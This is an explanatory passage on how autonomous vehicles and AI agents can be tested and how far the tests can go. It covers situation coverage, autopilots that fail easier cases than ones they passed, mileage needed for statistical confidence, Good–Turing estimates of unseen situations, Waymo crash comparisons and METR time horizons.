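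Researchers have adapted combinatorial methods to machine learning. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) compares data sets by finding the combinations of values that appear in one but not the other. Suppose a network's training images include snow by day and rain by night, but never snow by night. Comparing them with a test set that includes snow by night would reveal the missing pair, even though snow and night each appear in the training images. Testers first have to divide continuous quantities into ranges, so the result depends on where they put the divisions.

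*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. This is evidence that the listed factors matter to a network, but it does not show that testing combinations of six factors is enough to find the network's faults.

Kuhn (2019) wrote in *Interaction Explosion* that the environment of an autonomous system is in some sense always new, and that failures often arise when the system meets conditions missing from its training data. He recommended measuring how well test environments represent real ones, which is a more modest aim than effectively exhaustive testing and more suitable for a vehicle.

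### Situation coverage

Software testers usually measure how much of the program their tests cover, for instance the share of its lines that have run at least once. In *Situation coverage*, a University of York report, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) explain why this is not enough for a robot. They imagine a delivery robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, brakes on snow-covered grass to stop short of some children, and slides towards them. If its software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, a tester could run every line without ever trying snow.

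Their alternative is to define a set of situations outside the robot and measure how many of them the tests have exercised. In their worked example, a junction may have a road in each of four directions, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes, excluding the case with no roads. The vehicle may meet a car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian, so covering each kind of road user at each shape of junction means testing 15 × 4 = 60 combinations.

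A less demanding tester might ask only that each shape and each road user appear somewhere in the tests. That would leave 19 boxes to tick, but the vehicle might never meet a lorry at a crossroads. In a weak form of the 60-box version, a box is ticked if a lorry and a crossroads were on the same map. In the stronger form, it is ticked only if the vehicle had to respond to the lorry at the crossroads, which testers can establish only by watching the run.

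Such a test might reveal that the vehicle's software does not allow for the time a lorry takes to clear a junction, or for the way its rear swings out. The test might also miss the fault, because the criterion does not specify the two vehicles' directions or speeds. Alexander and colleagues accept that a test programme could tick all 60 boxes without including the dangerous case. They recommend the measure as one check among several.

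Every such measure relies on what they call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that a system behaves, or at least fails, in the same way throughout a box. They argue that testers need a theory to justify this assumption, perhaps drawn from past accidents or a model of how robots work. Without one, 100 per cent coverage means only that testers ran a test in every box. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes finding a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage as an open problem.

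Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They put two vehicles on conflicting paths at a T-junction in 12 different ways and varied eight aspects of the weather and road surface, each with six levels. That makes about 20 million combinations (12 × 6⁸). Their program kept a separate count for each level and each conflict, and favoured those it had used least.

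There were only 12 + 48 = 60 items to count, so as few as 12 well-chosen runs could cover them all. Those runs would exercise only 12 of the 20 million combinations. Coverage for the same tests would therefore be 100 per cent if counted by item and 0.00006 per cent if counted by combination.

Tahir and Alexander planted faults in the vehicle to compare their method with random testing. Both methods triggered about the same number of faults, although they believe that theirs revealed more about the vehicle's weaknesses, especially in unusual cases. The similar counts are less surprising given how quickly random tests find faults that depend on only a few factors. The comparison also provides little evidence about faults that nobody would think of planting.

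York's method has since spread to other machines. *SCALOFT* (2025) applies it to a drone in a mine, and *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) combines it with probabilities. Both still depend on the uniformity hypothesis for any conclusion about situations outside their tests.

### Autopilots that pass hard tests and fail easier ones

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked assumptions of this kind on eight openly available autopilots. They call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test means it will also pass easier ones. For example, a rational autopilot that merges safely when another car is approaching from 30 metres away will also merge safely, or wait, when the car is 60 metres away and everything else is the same. If an autopilot is rational, testers could concentrate on the hardest cases that a vehicle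 can physically handle.

Five of the eight autopilots failed this condition. All four end-to-end neural network autopilots had collisions or other safety failures in cases easier than ones they had passed. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of tests, depending on the autopilot and the manoeuvre. Only one of the four modular autopilots failed in this way, in 3.9 per cent of its lane-change tests.

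Some failures depended on details that should not have mattered. One autopilot merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the junction but waited when the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres. Waiting was safe, but the extra car gave the autopilot no reason to wait. Li and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which autopilots passed a case and then failed it when the testers rotated the whole scene on the map. A uniformity hypothesis that grouped cases by relative distance and speed would have been wrong for those autopilots.

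Li and colleagues also tested autopilots for what they call determinacy, which means behaving consistently when a test starts partway through a manoeuvre the autopilot has already completed. None of the eight autopilots had it when accelerating, and only one had it when braking. When Apollo started at 27.5 metres per second (99 km/h), it needed 26 metres more to stop than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 metres per second. In another case, an autopilot crossed a junction safely, but when the testers restarted it from a point it had passed through on that run, it accelerated less and hit another car.

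When the conditions hold, a test programme needs far fewer tests. Li and colleagues describe a crossing by four quantities: the vehicle's speed, its distance from the junction, and the distances of two other vehicles. The 50 values used here for each quantity are illustrative.

| What testers can assume | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50⁴ = 6,250,000 |
| Rational, so only the hardest positions of the other vehicles matter | 50² = 2,500 |
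| Also determinate, so only the longest approach matters | 50 |
| Also changes steadily with speed, so a few speeds are enough | perhaps 5 |

The environment is the same in every row. The number of tests falls because the controller behaves more regularly, just as one line of algebra covered every error for the one-line controller. Li and colleagues conclude that designers have to make autopilots testable from the start, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee rationality in an end-to-end neural network.

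They also write that without determinacy, even a simple braking requirement may need infinitely many tests. This claim is too strong, because a proven limit on how much the stopping distance can vary would also reduce the testing needed. They tested open research and development autopilots in simulation, so the percentages may not apply to commercial robotaxis. But the results do show that testers have to check a uniformity hypothesis before relying on it.

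Li and colleagues also warn about tests that nobody could pass. One earlier set of simulations placed other vehicles at random and kept them at constant speed, and those vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. A high failure count in such a programme is poor evidence of how well the autopilot drives.

### Sampling from actual use

A tester who wants only an overall failure rate can count failures on ordinary trips, without a list of situations. If the vehicle fails on a proportion p of trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p.

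After 3/p trips without a failure, she can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, because a vehicle with a rate of p or more would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without one. Establishing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without a failure, whether the city contains ten kinds of situation or ten billion, because the formula does not include the variety of the environment.

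The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the failure is. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons, Khastgir and colleagues, 2019) gives accident rates for British drivers in 2016. The last row of the table uses the US death rate.

| Event | Human drivers | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim (UK) | 1 per 75,000 miles | 225,000 |
| Accident reported to police (UK) | 1 per 2.4 million miles | 7.2 million |
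| Serious injury (UK) | 1 per 12.6 million miles | 38 million |
| Death (US) | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their study, reports that a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

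That would show only that the vehicles were no worse than people. A test with a good chance of showing that they were 20 per cent better, if they were, would take about 11 billion miles. RAND concluded that some uncertainty about safety would remain even with other testing methods, and that regulations should be able to change with the technology.

Some engineers set a much stricter target than the human rate. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, considered one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is comparable to aviation requirements. Checking that rate by driving would take at least a billion hours, and several times that for statistical confidence. The 3/p rule gives 3 billion hours, or 342 years of nonstop driving by a fleet of 1,000 vehicles. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement at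 around 10⁻⁸ failures an hour and considers that rate out of reach for current AI components. Checking it would take the same fleet 34 years.

An update can reset the count of failure-free miles, because those miles were driven with the earlier version. Koopman and colleagues therefore say that each build of the hardware and software would need billions of varied miles. Driving alone is a practical way to measure common failures, but it cannot practically establish extremely low failure rates before release. This limit comes from the rarity of the failures, not from requisite variety.

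### When the sample stops representing the road

The 3/p rule assumes that test trips come from the same operational profile as later trips. Li and colleagues object to mileage as a criterion mainly because distance does not measure how well the driving covered real conditions. Simulated miles have the same weakness. The ten maps built into CARLA contain only two roundabouts, so a vehicle on random routes could drive a long distance and rarely encounter one.

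A new situation can make the assumption false even if the original sample was perfect. Suppose a vehicle always fails when it meets a new type of temporary barrier, which at first appears on 1 trip in 10 million. After 3 million trips without a failure, testers correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. Then the city adopts the barrier for all its roadworks, and it appears on 1 trip in 1,000, which raises the failure rate to a thousand times the testers' limit.

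Testers can correct for a change that affects only how often familiar conditions occur. If a vehicle has 1 failure per million trips in dry weather and 10 per million in rain, its overall rate is 1.9 per million in a city where it rains on 10 per cent of trips. In a city where it rains on half of trips, the rate should be 5.5 per million, if rain has the same effect there. Testers cannot make this correction for a barrier that does not appear in the records.

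Trips may also not be independent, as in the San Francisco power cut. A tester should count such an event as one trial, however many vehicles it affects, so she will have very few trials of that kind.

Koopman and colleagues think the work of discovering what a vehicle must handle never ends, partly because the world keeps changing. Testing a sample of situations can therefore address the problem of having too many to test, but not the possibility that the environment may later contain different ones.

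### Estimating how much nobody has seen

Statisticians do have a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a company sorts a million trips into types, one type for each trip, and finds 40 types that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip will be of a new type is

40 / 1,000,000 = 4 in 100,000.

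Exactly 40 of the million trips were of a type that occurred only once. If any one of these trips were removed, its type would not appear among the others. So a trip drawn at random from these records had about a 40 in a million chance of being new relative to the rest, and the next trip should have about the same chance. The company can make this estimate without knowing how many types exist or what the unseen ones are.

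The result depends on how finely the company sorts its trips. If it records the position of every leaf, every trip is a new type and the estimate is 100 per cent, whereas if it distinguishes only wet from dry, the estimate is zero. The types are useful only if they separate trips that the vehicle might handle differently, which is the uniformity hypothesis again. The estimate also assumes a stable operational profile, and it measures how often new types occur but not how dangerous they are.

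In *Did we test all scenarios for automated and autonomous driving systems?* (2019), Hauer and colleagues compared recording every type of scenario with the coupon collector's problem, a standard puzzle about how many packets a person has to buy to get every picture card in a set. If 100 types of scenario are equally common, testers need about 519 recordings on average to see them all, and about 760 to be 95 per cent sure of having done so.

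Some types of scenario are rarer than others, and the rarest determine how many recordings testers need. A type that occurs in 1 recording out of 100,000 takes about 300,000 recordings to catch with 95 per cent probability, by the same arithmetic as the 3/p rule. To use the method to decide when to stop collecting, testers therefore have to assume how many types there are or how rare the rarest one is. In an open environment, they have to choose a frequency below which they will accept missing a type.

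### What Waymo's crash record can establish

Waymo's driverless taxis have travelled far enough for researchers to compare some of their crash rates with those of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025) did so in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, using data to January 2025. Compared with the human benchmark for the same areas, the taxis had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

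The second figure is based on very few crashes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 39 to 99 per cent. Even the lower end would be a large improvement. But at the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so the study covered too few miles to show much about fatal crashes. Waymo's published total passed 100 million miles later in 2025, and larger totals will make it possible to compare fatal crashes as well.

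The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the crash data because US rules require companies to report crashes. The human benchmark is less certain because people do not report every minor accident, and the researchers had to estimate the missing ones. The vehicles operated in chosen areas and received software updates during the period, so the result is an average across software versions on those roads.

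It is still strong evidence that people can learn something useful about a controller in an open environment. Nobody listed all the disturbances in those cities, yet the vehicles' injury record was measurably better than that of human drivers. The same record did not predict the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, because an average over ordinary days contains very little information about such an event.

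### A test suite that AI agents have outgrown

Tests can also become inadequate because the system improves while the environment stays the same. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, gives AI agents software and research tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours. It then estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

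A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. METR had put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the 50 per cent point, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, METR largely has to guess where that point is.

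If two models both pass every task, the tests cannot show which is better. The same is true of a fixed set of driving scenarios once every new version passes it. Testers therefore have to keep adding harder tasks, but a task that takes a person several weeks is expensive to write and slow to check. METR's horizon also measures ability, so even a reliable figure would not measure how often an agent does harm on tasks it can complete.

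### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Kuhn and colleagues' study of software failures is a good model for a study of learned driving systems. Investigators could take several hundred failures of these systems and record how many factors each one required and whether the developers had listed those factors before release. If nearly all the failures required six listed factors or fewer, combinatorial tests could replace most of the tests that are impossible to run. If many involved an unlisted factor, covering more combinations of the listed ones would not help. The investigators would have to report the failures they could not explain, so that the count included the difficult cases.

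Companies could also publish the Good–Turing estimate for each successive million trips, with the types of situation fixed in advance by someone outside the company. A steady fall towards zero would suggest that the environment is nearly closed for practical purposes. If the estimate levelled off at 4 in 100,000, new situations would keep arriving however long the company tested, and it would need to assess how the vehicle copes with them.

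The share of new situations that a vehicle handles safely can also be measured. Suppose it handles 99 out of 100 new types safely the first time it meets them. New situations would then cause harm on 4 trips in 10 million, and a regulator could compare this with the risk from human drivers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 first encounters end in harm, the company would need about 300 first encounters without harm, which would take 7.5 million trips. Several fleets are large enough to attempt this, or soon will be.

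The most demanding test would be to predict a company's crash rate in a new city. Before entering the city, the company could publish the rate it expects from its simulations, its coverage figures and its record elsewhere, and an independent body could compare that with the actual rate over the first 50 million miles there. Repeated success in different cities would justify relying on the methods behind the predictions, while repeated failure would support those who think that a sample from one environment provides too little information about the next. Neither result would satisfy someone who requires proof about every situation a vehicle might meet, because no amount of driving could provide it.
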